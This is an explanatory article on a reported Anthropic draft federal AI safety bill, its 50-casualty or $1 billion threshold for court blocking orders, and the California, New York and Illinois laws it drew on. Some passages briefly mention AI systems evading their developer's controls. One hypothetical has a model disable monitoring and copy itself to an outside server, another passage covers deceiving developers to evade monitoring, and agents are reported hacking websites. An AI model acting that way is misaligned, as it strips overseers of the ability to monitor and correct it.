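# The 50-Deaths-or-$1-Billion Threshold in Anthropic's Draft Federal AI Safety Bill

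## Anthropic's draft bill and the leak of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft law on AI safety that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, a federal court could block a model only if the government showed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evading its developer's control. Headlines shortened this threshold to "50 deaths or $1 billion". Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) was harsher. The draft requires only a risk of such harm, so the government could seek to block a model before anyone had died.

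The text, usually called a "draft bill," was a company's proposal. Only a senator or representative can introduce a bill in Congress, and none introduced this one. Companies, unions and advocacy groups often give draft language to congressional staff, who may use all, some or none of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that Politico did not report which lawmakers had seen Anthropic's draft or whether anyone planned to introduce it.

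### The company and the terms

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. The company builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world while warning that they could cause a catastrophe. It justifies this partly by arguing that a company at the front of the field gets a hearing in Washington and can use it to press for strict rules. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this has been a big part of Anthropic's stated strategy for years. That helps explain why a draft that safety advocates found weak caused such a stir.

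A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to specify in a statute, so legislators usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models and safety practices and reports what it finds. The arrangement resembles a financial audit and has the same weakness, because the company being evaluated may also pay the evaluator.

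Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It matters a great deal in American AI policy because the states passed laws first. California, New York and Illinois all regulate frontier AI, and a federal law could replace their laws with stronger or weaker rules, or remove them and put little in their place.

### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

The draft bill grew out of the Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy recommendations that Anthropic published in June 2026, mainly for the US federal government. State laws already required developers to describe their safety practices publicly, and Anthropic had supported those laws. But *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page that introduced the framework, argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of high-severity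 software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and browser. Quartz reported that Amodei, in an accompanying essay, compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but subject to binding safety rules because they can do harm on a large scale.

The proposed rules would cover few companies. Under Anthropic's framework (2026), they would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained such a model would be exempt until it crossed one of the financial thresholds, which it could do through research spending alone, with almost no sales. Anthropic expected the compute threshold to become outdated, since training a dangerous model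 may take less computation over time, and suggested that a test based on capabilities might then make sense.

The obligations covered four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research and development, which Anthropic included because it could amplify the other three. The first three are the listed causes in the draft bill, the only sources of harm that can justify blocking a model. Automated research is not a listed cause, though Hashim says the draft has provisions on it elsewhere.

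In the framework, Anthropic defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model would contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage", without giving a number of deaths or a dollar figure. In a footnote, it recommended that legislators follow the definition in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The federal draft followed that recommendation and took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from SB 53.

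Under the framework, each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, then publish a review that included any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the danger. Anthropic recognized that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested remedies such as having governments rate evaluators, randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers, and paying evaluators from a common industry fund. It also recommended that governments publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

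The power to block models was the boldest request, and the one on which Anthropic was least definite. The company wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and then offered legislators a menu. A government agency could review the published reports and look for violations:

- a developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluations;
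- the evaluator lacked the necessary qualifications or had a stake in the outcome;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from a model as deployed, even with its safeguards active.

The agency could fine a developer, ban it from deploying further models until it had fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed possible checks on the agency. Legislators could require it to sue for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. If a catastrophe was imminent, they could let it impose a provisional remedy immediately, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic said legislators could combine these options as they chose, so the framework left open how hard it should be to stop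 a model. The draft bill had to settle that question, and most of the later dispute was about how it did so.

Anthropic was firmer about state law, writing that Congress should not preempt it without enacting a federal regime that met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, preemption should cover only the functions that the federal law took over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

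### The summer before the leak

Anthropic's relations with the federal government were poor by this time. According to Quartz, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration had responded by adding it to a national security blacklist. Over the summer the administration also imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Politico, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, reported that officials settled the matter in "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company's executives. Anthropic was asking for the government to have the power to stop AI models in the same months that the government had stopped two of its own, with little visible procedure. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that had become focused on protecting itself. This is an inference about motive,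 but it fits the order of events.

Public worry was also growing because leading AI laboratories had disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, hacked or probed websites and platforms. Politico noted that none of the incidents reported by mid-October appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents still drew Congress's attention. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported on plans for a closed-door session where lawmakers would hear from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

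Around the start of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning startled some lawmakers into paying attention before Congress returned from its summer break. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already working on a bipartisan safety bill, and AI companies and advocacy groups were sending comments on its unpublished text. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Anthropic's draft was usually compared with it.

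Amodei also argued for slowing down. On 12 September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported his argument that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time making the models safe. His statement was still recent when the draft bill leaked a month later.

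### How the draft reached Congress and the press

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's account of the draft's origin in a post on X. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post at length. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had been promoting the ideas in its framework for months, and that federal policymakers wanted to see those ideas as a bill. His team drafted the legislative language and shared it with "a small number of congressional offices" already working on the subject. Cimino did not say when this happened, but Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, believed Anthropic was still offering the draft as late as September, after the summer's incidents had changed the political mood.

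Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on Friday 16 October, citing three anonymous people with knowledge of the effort. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) had spread the main provisions widely by that evening. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the laboratories' models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington for a blocking order, which would stop a model's release or use. The draft barred every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. It would also require developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, and would preempt some state laws on the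 same matters.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A few days later, Cimino was more guarded, calling the draft language "for discussion" and saying it left out some things that Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. The two statements are compatible, but the spokesperson's suggests that Anthropic wanted Congress to enact the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, while Cimino's makes it sound more like a starting point for negotiation.

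### The backlash

Criticism began within hours and came mostly from people who had counted Anthropic as an ally. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, objected that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence. In an article on Monday 19 October, Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The harm threshold was among the complaints, but much of the early anger concerned preemption, the evaluators and the burden that Commerce would face in court.

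By then Cimino had replied, conceding that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promising to revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, noted that the episode was awkward for a company that had built its name on calling for tough rules. Calvin wrote on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue.

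Amodei himself answered Calvin on 21 October, in a long post on X. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said he was "proud of our track record" and listed nine decisions that he thought had hurt Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. One was the decision to hold back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks were ready. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better in the argument, but he did not admit to safety mistakes.

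On 7 December, nearly seven weeks later, Amodei acknowledged mistakes in how the draft came about and said that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

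## What the threshold requires and what remains possible below it

Politico described the threshold in a single paragraph, and most other outlets worked from that. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes the paragraph. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of "killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people" or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evading its developer's controls.

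Some outlets changed the threshold's wording. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) has the right figure in its headline but gives "at least $1 billion" and "50 or more" people further down. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) opens with "Fifty deaths or serious injuries" and later gives the number as over 50. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) leaves out "seriously", so any injury seems to count.

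Politico's report and California's SB 53 settle these discrepancies. Politico had the draft and reported "more than" for both figures and "seriously injuring" for the people. SB 53, from which Anthropic took the numbers, has the same wording on each point. Exactly 50 deaths and serious injuries combined would therefore fall short, as would exactly $1 billion, and minor injuries would not count. Leaving out "seriously" makes the threshold look easier to meet than it is, while the shorthand "50 deaths" makes it look harder because it leaves out the injured.

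### Why no one need have died

KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026) shows how the common misreading arose. A reader who saw only that headline could easily conclude that the government would have to wait for the 51st death, but the station's one-line description accurately refers to models that "risk" 50 deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* also goes on to say that the deaths or damage need only be "on the line".

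Suppose an evaluator tests a model before release and finds that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the developer's safeguards would not prevent this. Commerce could go to court before anyone was harmed, but it would have to prove the danger, which may be hard.

Past deaths would not be enough either. Suppose a model carried out a cyberattack that killed 60 people in March, and its developer had fixed the fault by April. Commerce could use the attack as evidence of what such models can do, but it would still have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of further harm on that scale. Compensation or punishment for the March deaths would have to come through other laws.

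The reported test also specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Read literally, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a near certainty of 60 deaths are both risks of killing more than 50 people. Politico's paragraph contains no percentage and no word such as "probable", so a judge would have to decide what chance was high enough, guided mainly by the words "foreseeable" and "imminent".

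### Foreseeable and imminent

Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it, even if they could not have predicted exactly how it would happen. This part of the test looks fairly easy to meet for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because frontier developers already test their models for these dangers and publish the results. A developer that had written at length about a risk would struggle to convince a judge that no one could have foreseen it.

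"Imminent" is a more demanding word than "material." SB 53 and Anthropic's June 2026 framework both refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and neither definition requires the risk to be imminent. A material risk is one large enough to matter, whenever the harm might arrive, while in ordinary English an imminent event is about to happen. Politico's paragraph does not show whether the draft keeps "material" alongside "imminent" or replaces it.

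The draft contains the phrase "imminent enumerated risk", which Bot Mutiny quotes from Politico's report. This suggests that a risk would have to be of a listed kind and size, and also imminent, before an evaluator had to report it or a judge could act on it. The bill text that Rep. Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same two-part structure, defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

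That definition shows that "imminent" could describe either the harm or the risk of it, and the difference would matter a great deal in court. Suppose a model already on sale could help someone build a biological weapon over the course of a year. The deaths would be at least a year away, so the harm is not imminent in the ordinary sense, but the risk is present now because anyone could start today. Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, the government could argue that a present risk is enough. If Anthropic's draft has no similar definition, the developer could argue that the government must show an attack is close. That reading would make the power much narrower, and it is unclear whether anyone could ever prove that an attack is close.

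On either reading, a dangerous capability alone would probably not meet the threshold. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic described the target as a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". The framework similarly refers to the risk a model poses as deployed, with its safeguards active. A developer could therefore concede that its model can generate instructions for making a pathogen and still defend the case by showing that users cannot get it to provide them.

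### Counting people and money

The casualty figure combines deaths and serious injuries, so a forecast of mostly injuries could meet it. Politico's paragraph does not define a serious injury. Without a definition, a judge might borrow one from elsewhere in federal law. One criminal statute defines serious bodily injury as involving a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, lasting and obvious disfigurement, or lasting loss of the use of a body part, organ or mental faculty. Under a definition like that, permanent lung damage would count, but a night in hospital for observation would not.

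The meaning of "damage" is less certain. Politico wrote "damages", which in law normally means money a court awards to someone who wins a lawsuit, but the context makes clear that it refers to harm. SB 53 is narrower, counting only damage to property or loss of it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, likewise describes the House bill's $1 billion figure as applying to property.

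If Anthropic's draft counts only property damage or loss, as SB 53 does, some very expensive events might not reach the $1 billion threshold. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a card payment network for a week and shops lose $3 billion in sales, but the attackers destroy no equipment and steal no money. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so wiped databases could count, but it is far from clear that lost sales would. If the draft covers economic loss in general, the same attack would easily exceed the threshold.

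It is similarly unclear whether the draft requires the harm to come from a single incident. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both do, but Politico's paragraph does not mention it. The best evidence is Cimino's statement that the threshold in the draft "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", which makes it likely that the draft copied both the property wording and the single-incident rule. But he was defending the numbers when he wrote that, and may not have meant that all the surrounding wording was copied too.

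A single-incident rule would matter most for cyberattacks. One piece of malicious software that spread through 400 hospitals would probably be one incident. If 400 criminals each used the same model to attack a different hospital, a court could well count 400 incidents, each too small to meet the threshold, even though the patients would be no better off.

### The listed causes

Bloomberg described the first cause as the model "creating or releasing a biological weapon", which suggests that the AI must do the work itself. Politico's wording is broader and requires only that the risk stem from the creation or release of such a weapon. It would cover a person who built one with a model's help, the case that most biosecurity researchers worry about. Neither Politico's list nor the risk categories in Anthropic's framework include chemical weapons.

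Politico's phrase "evading its developer's controls" is also easier to satisfy than Bloomberg's version, in which AI goes beyond human control. A model that disabled its developer's monitoring and copied itself to an outside server would have evaded the developer's controls even if an engineer could still switch it off. The evasion would justify a blocking order only if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above one of the two figures.

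It is unclear whether Anthropic's draft covers cyberattacks that people direct. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If Anthropic's draft copied that condition, an attack that a criminal gang planned and directed with a model's help might not qualify under this heading. Politico's list uses only the word "cyberattack", which would cover attacks with or without human direction. Few other details would make as much practical difference, because people already use AI models as hacking tools.

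The list excludes all other causes, including faulty medical advice, encouragement of suicide, errors in the control of vehicles or power plants, and fraud. The draft would not make such harms lawful, but they could not justify a blocking order, whatever their size.

### Some invented cases

In each of the invented cases below, Commerce has convinced the judge that the harm is foreseeable and imminent, so only its size and cause are in doubt.

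| Forecast harm | Does it meet the threshold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on hospitals: 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries | Yes | Deaths and serious injuries add up to 55 |
| A cyberattack on a railway: exactly 50 deaths | No | The number must be more than 50 |
| A cyberattack on a chemical plant: 49 casualties and $999 million in damage | No | Each figure falls short, and people and money do not add together |
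| A cyberattack on power stations: no casualties, $1.2 billion in wrecked equipment | Yes | Either figure is enough |
| Wrong drug doses from a hospital assistant: 200 deaths | No | The cause is not on the list |
| A nerve agent made with a model's help: 200 deaths | No, on Politico's wording | The list covers biological weapons only |
| Twenty separate cyberattacks: 10 casualties each | Unsettled | The answer depends on whether the draft has a single-incident rule |

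TechSpot joked about the third case, writing that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". That harm would fall below the threshold for a blocking order, but the developer would still face lawsuits from the 49 families and the plant's owner.

The exact threshold would also matter less in court than on paper, because the government would be presenting a forecast. No evaluator can predict that a cyberattack will hurt 49 people rather than 51. A more realistic estimate would be 20 to 400, which a judge could consider a risk of more than 50 casualties. The threshold would matter most when physical circumstances limited the harm, as in an attack that could injure only the 40 people who worked at one site.

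The 200 deaths from wrong doses are a more serious difficulty, because Commerce would have no case under the draft even if it could prove beyond doubt that the deaths were coming. If the same model had given the wrong doses after evading its developer's controls, the government could have gone to court over a risk of 51 deaths. In the framework, Anthropic justifies the distinction on the grounds that its chosen categories involve harm that is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Two hundred deaths are also severe and irreversible, so the argument must be that other laws deal better with unsafe medical products.

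### From the evaluator to the judge

The procedure would normally begin with an independent evaluator examining a developer's models. The developer could pay for this, provided the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to draft text quoted by Politico. That condition would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but it would not stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator the following year.

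The evaluator would have 72 hours to warn Commerce, starting only when it completed its assessment, which might take weeks. Under the reported wording, an evaluator that got an alarming result on the third day of a six-week review would not have to report it until three days after the review ended. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the draft would forbid an earlier warning, and a responsible evaluator would presumably give one. The House bill also allows 72 hours, but Rep. Trahan's office says the duty applies to an evaluator that "determines" that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which could happen before the assessment was finished.

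Commerce would then decide whether to petition the federal district court in Washington. According to Hashim, the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's report. Cimino described the aim as a petition "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", which leaves some doubt about whether Commerce could go to court without such an assessment, for instance after a whistleblower's tip.

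In practice, the evaluator's work would be hard to replace. Mowshowitz points out that the government's only source of information inside the laboratory would probably be an evaluator the laboratory chose. Commerce would have to build an independent case about a model it might know mainly through that evaluator's tests.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. When courts review a federal agency's decision, they often accept its findings of fact if the evidence reasonably supports them, even where the judge might have reached a different conclusion. Under the draft, however, if Commerce's scientists thought a model could help make a pathogen and the developer's scientists disagreed, the judge would have to decide who was right. The judge would also decide how much weight to give the evaluator's opinion.

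A judge could find that a model posed a risk of the required size and kind and still refuse to block it, or perhaps agree to something less than a full suspension. The draft would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". That harm could be large for a widely used model, because businesses might have built products on it, hospitals might depend on it, and the developer could lose a good part of its income.

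Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft contains no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider it anyway, because the petition would be about the danger to the public. Federal courts also ordinarily weigh the hardship on both sides and the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. But a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress mentioned only the harm of blocking the model because it wanted judges to give that harm special weight. Adding the missing instruction, which would take one sentence, would remove that argument.

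The published accounts give no deadline for the judge's decision. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can over urgent dangers in the workplace. Mowshowitz replied that under section 13 of the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take an AI model down first and argue about it afterwards. Anthropic's own framework had offered legislators a similar option, provisional remedies that would lapse unless a court upheld them. The reported provisions of the draft include no such remedy. Federal judges can generally issue short emergency orders, so the government might still be able to act quickly, but a developer could dispute whether that power applied when the draft had its own procedure.

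### Who else could stop a model

Commerce's route through the court matters more because the draft would close most other routes. Politico reported that the bar on other federal departments, agencies and officers would cover a model's development, deployment and internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model it has not released.

The draft might prevent the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, from ordering a developer to delete a frontier model, even for a violation that had nothing to do with catastrophe. The commission imposed that kind of remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition algorithms the company had built from users' photos. Under the draft, the commission could presumably still fine a developer or order it to stop deceiving customers. The effect on products that contain a model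 is harder to judge. If a regulator ordered a hospital to stop using a faulty dosing device that contained a model, the order would apply to the device, and the developer could keep the model on the market.

Cimino said the blocking power would not replace the government's other national security authorities or its export controls. This seems to conflict with the ban on suspensions by every other department and officer, unless the draft exempts those powers. The ban might not cover export controls, because Commerce itself administers most of them and the ban applies only to "other" departments. Export controls also restrict what a company may supply to foreigners and do not formally suspend a model, although they had shut down two of Anthropic's models that summer. If they remained fully in force, the government could still stop some models without proving a risk to 50 people or going to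 a judge first.

Politico reported that the draft would also preempt some state laws on public risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and critical incident reporting. Hashim names the main laws affected as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

At present, a state attorney general who believed that a new model would let criminals shut down hospitals could ask a state judge to stop the developer from offering it in that state, though the request might well fail because there is little precedent for it. Under the draft, the attorney general would instead have to persuade Commerce to bring a case in Washington. Calvin concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. If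 the reported terms are accurate, he is right about orders from state courts. It is less clear whether federal orders would be harder to get, because the draft would give Commerce a specific power to seek them while taking other agencies' powers away.

It is unclear who could block a model that poses a smaller risk from one of the listed causes. Suppose a model seems likely to enable a cyberattack with 40 casualties and modest damage. The risk is too small for Commerce to seek a blocking order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Whether a state could act would depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk in the preemption clause. If the clause uses the same figures as the threshold, a state court could step in over a risk of 40 casualties, but not 400. If the clause covers these kinds of risk at any size, nobody could stop the model in advance except under some surviving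 power such as export controls. Cimino said that the language favours the states where it is ambiguous, which supports the first reading, but he also admitted that the preemption wording was imprecise.

### What survives

Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, is the most important obligation that still applies below the threshold. Cimino wrote that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft preserves state common law on the subject, meaning the rules judges have developed through their decisions. The family of a single victim could therefore sue. Anthropic's framework goes further and recommends that compliance with the federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour under state law, so a developer that passed every evaluation could still lose in court.

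Unlike blocking orders, lawsuits usually come after the harm. The people suing must also show that the developer was legally responsible, which can be difficult when a criminal used the model or when several companies contributed to the product. The prospect of paying damages may still make developers more careful, but it is a weaker protection against the largest disasters, where the losses could exceed what a company could pay.

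State laws on child safety would also remain in force. Stanciuc adds civil rights laws to the list, and Cimino mentions whistleblower laws. Because the reported limit on state courts concerns catastrophic risk, a judge might still be able to suspend a chatbot under a state child-safety law for harming children, but not because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The federal bar would not prevent the child-safety suspension, since it applies to federal departments, agencies and officers.

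The draft's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, whistleblowers and incident reporting would apply however small the risk. The definition of a reportable incident in Anthropic's June framework is much broader than the threshold. It includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The developer would have 15 days to report. If the draft kept these terms, Commerce would learn of a loss of control that injured one person, but could not have the model blocked without evidence of a much larger future danger.

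In the draft, as Politico described it, the government could block a model only for a risk above the threshold, so breaking the rules would not be enough to justify a blocking order. Anthropic's framework, however, had listed missing evaluations and unqualified evaluators as possible grounds for a ban. Under the draft, a developer that skipped its evaluation might face a penalty, but its model could stay on the market. Skipping the evaluation would also deprive Commerce of the evidence most likely to show that the model was dangerous.

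Commerce could not close these gaps by regulation. Hashim reports that the draft never allows the department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion proved wrong, Congress would have to pass another law to change it.

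## How California's numbers spread through state AI laws

The numbers in Anthropic's draft come from SB 53, a California disclosure law that requires frontier developers to publish safety documents and report certain incidents but gives no one the power to block a model. Legislators in California and New York had earlier voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Those bills used different numbers, and neither ban survived. By July 2026, three states had enacted the SB 53 definition, which made it the natural one to copy into a federal draft.

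### SB 1047 and the first figure

SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier AI in California, included a dollar threshold early on. In its analysis of the March 2024 version, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed weapons that caused mass casualties, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting criminally on its own.

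The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed in August, used the term "critical harm". A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon qualified if it caused "mass casualties". A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or conduct by a lightly supervised model that would be a crime if a person did it, qualified if it caused "mass casualties or at least five hundred million dollars" of damage. The bill set no number for mass casualties, so a judge would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. Unlike SB 53, it also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, adjusted the $500 million for inflation and counted a series of cyberattacks together.

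The definition of critical harm mattered because SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable one. The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction. The heaviest penalties applied if a violation injured even one person, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, whether or not the damage reached $500 million. For a first violation, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

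In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to remove or modify provisions of the bill, including "broad pre-harm enforcement", which lets the state act against a developer before a catastrophe has happened. The company wanted the state to focus on holding developers responsible for catastrophes that did happen, since nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. The legislature cut back the enforcement powers, and in August Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. It still objected to some provisions, including the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, which Anthropic (2024) called "a vector for overreach". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

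Two years later, the central power in Anthropic's own draft was the government's ability to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. The company had changed its mind about giving government such a power. The draft required a judge's approval, an imminent risk, and a cause from a short list, conditions that seem intended to address the company's earlier concern about overreach.

### From 100 casualties to 50

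In 2025, bills in both California and New York used a threshold of 100 casualties. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed defined critical harm as the "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property", according to the text in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. An earlier version of California's SB 53 had almost the same thresholds, more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. HB 3506, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, also used those figures.

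SB 53 changed before it passed. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property".

Halving the casualty figure brought more risks within the law. The new wording on money may have had the opposite effect, because "property" is arguably narrower than "rights in money or property". The law also excludes losses in the value of equity, so a $5 billion fall in a company's market value after a cyberattack would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

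Anthropic's draft took its numbers from SB 53 but, according to Politico, covers fewer causes of harm. SB 53 covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The draft, as Politico described it, does not cover a nerve agent made with a model's help, but a California developer has to assess that risk and publish a summary of its findings.

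Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Newsom later signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York then adopted California's definition under pressure from its governor. As first passed, the RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. But its test of causation was demanding, since the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes in comparing the act with SB 53.

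Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's RAISE Act with a text that copied SB 53 "nearly verbatim", City & State New York (2025) reported, and legislators at first rejected it as too weak. She had reportedly threatened a veto unless they replaced the whole bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise that replaced much of the bill with California's language but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. The New York State Senate's official text of those amendments includes "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars" and the single-incident rule. She signed them on 27 March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

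New York's law became stricter on casualties, because the threshold fell from 100 to 51. Yet the legislators who had resisted the governor's text were right to see it as a weakening, because it followed the California model, which has no ban on deployment. Losing that ban matters far more than the change in the casualty threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told The New York Times that having similar laws in two large states was good for policy overall, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*.

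### Three bills in Illinois

Illinois legislators considered at least three uses of the figures in 2026, and only the one closest to California's became law. Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill, SB 315, on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like SB 53, it defines catastrophic risk as harm to "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a common regulatory template.

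SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including by following its own published safety framework, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments dealt with concerns from Anthropic and others about who could act as an auditor and how to protect proprietary information.

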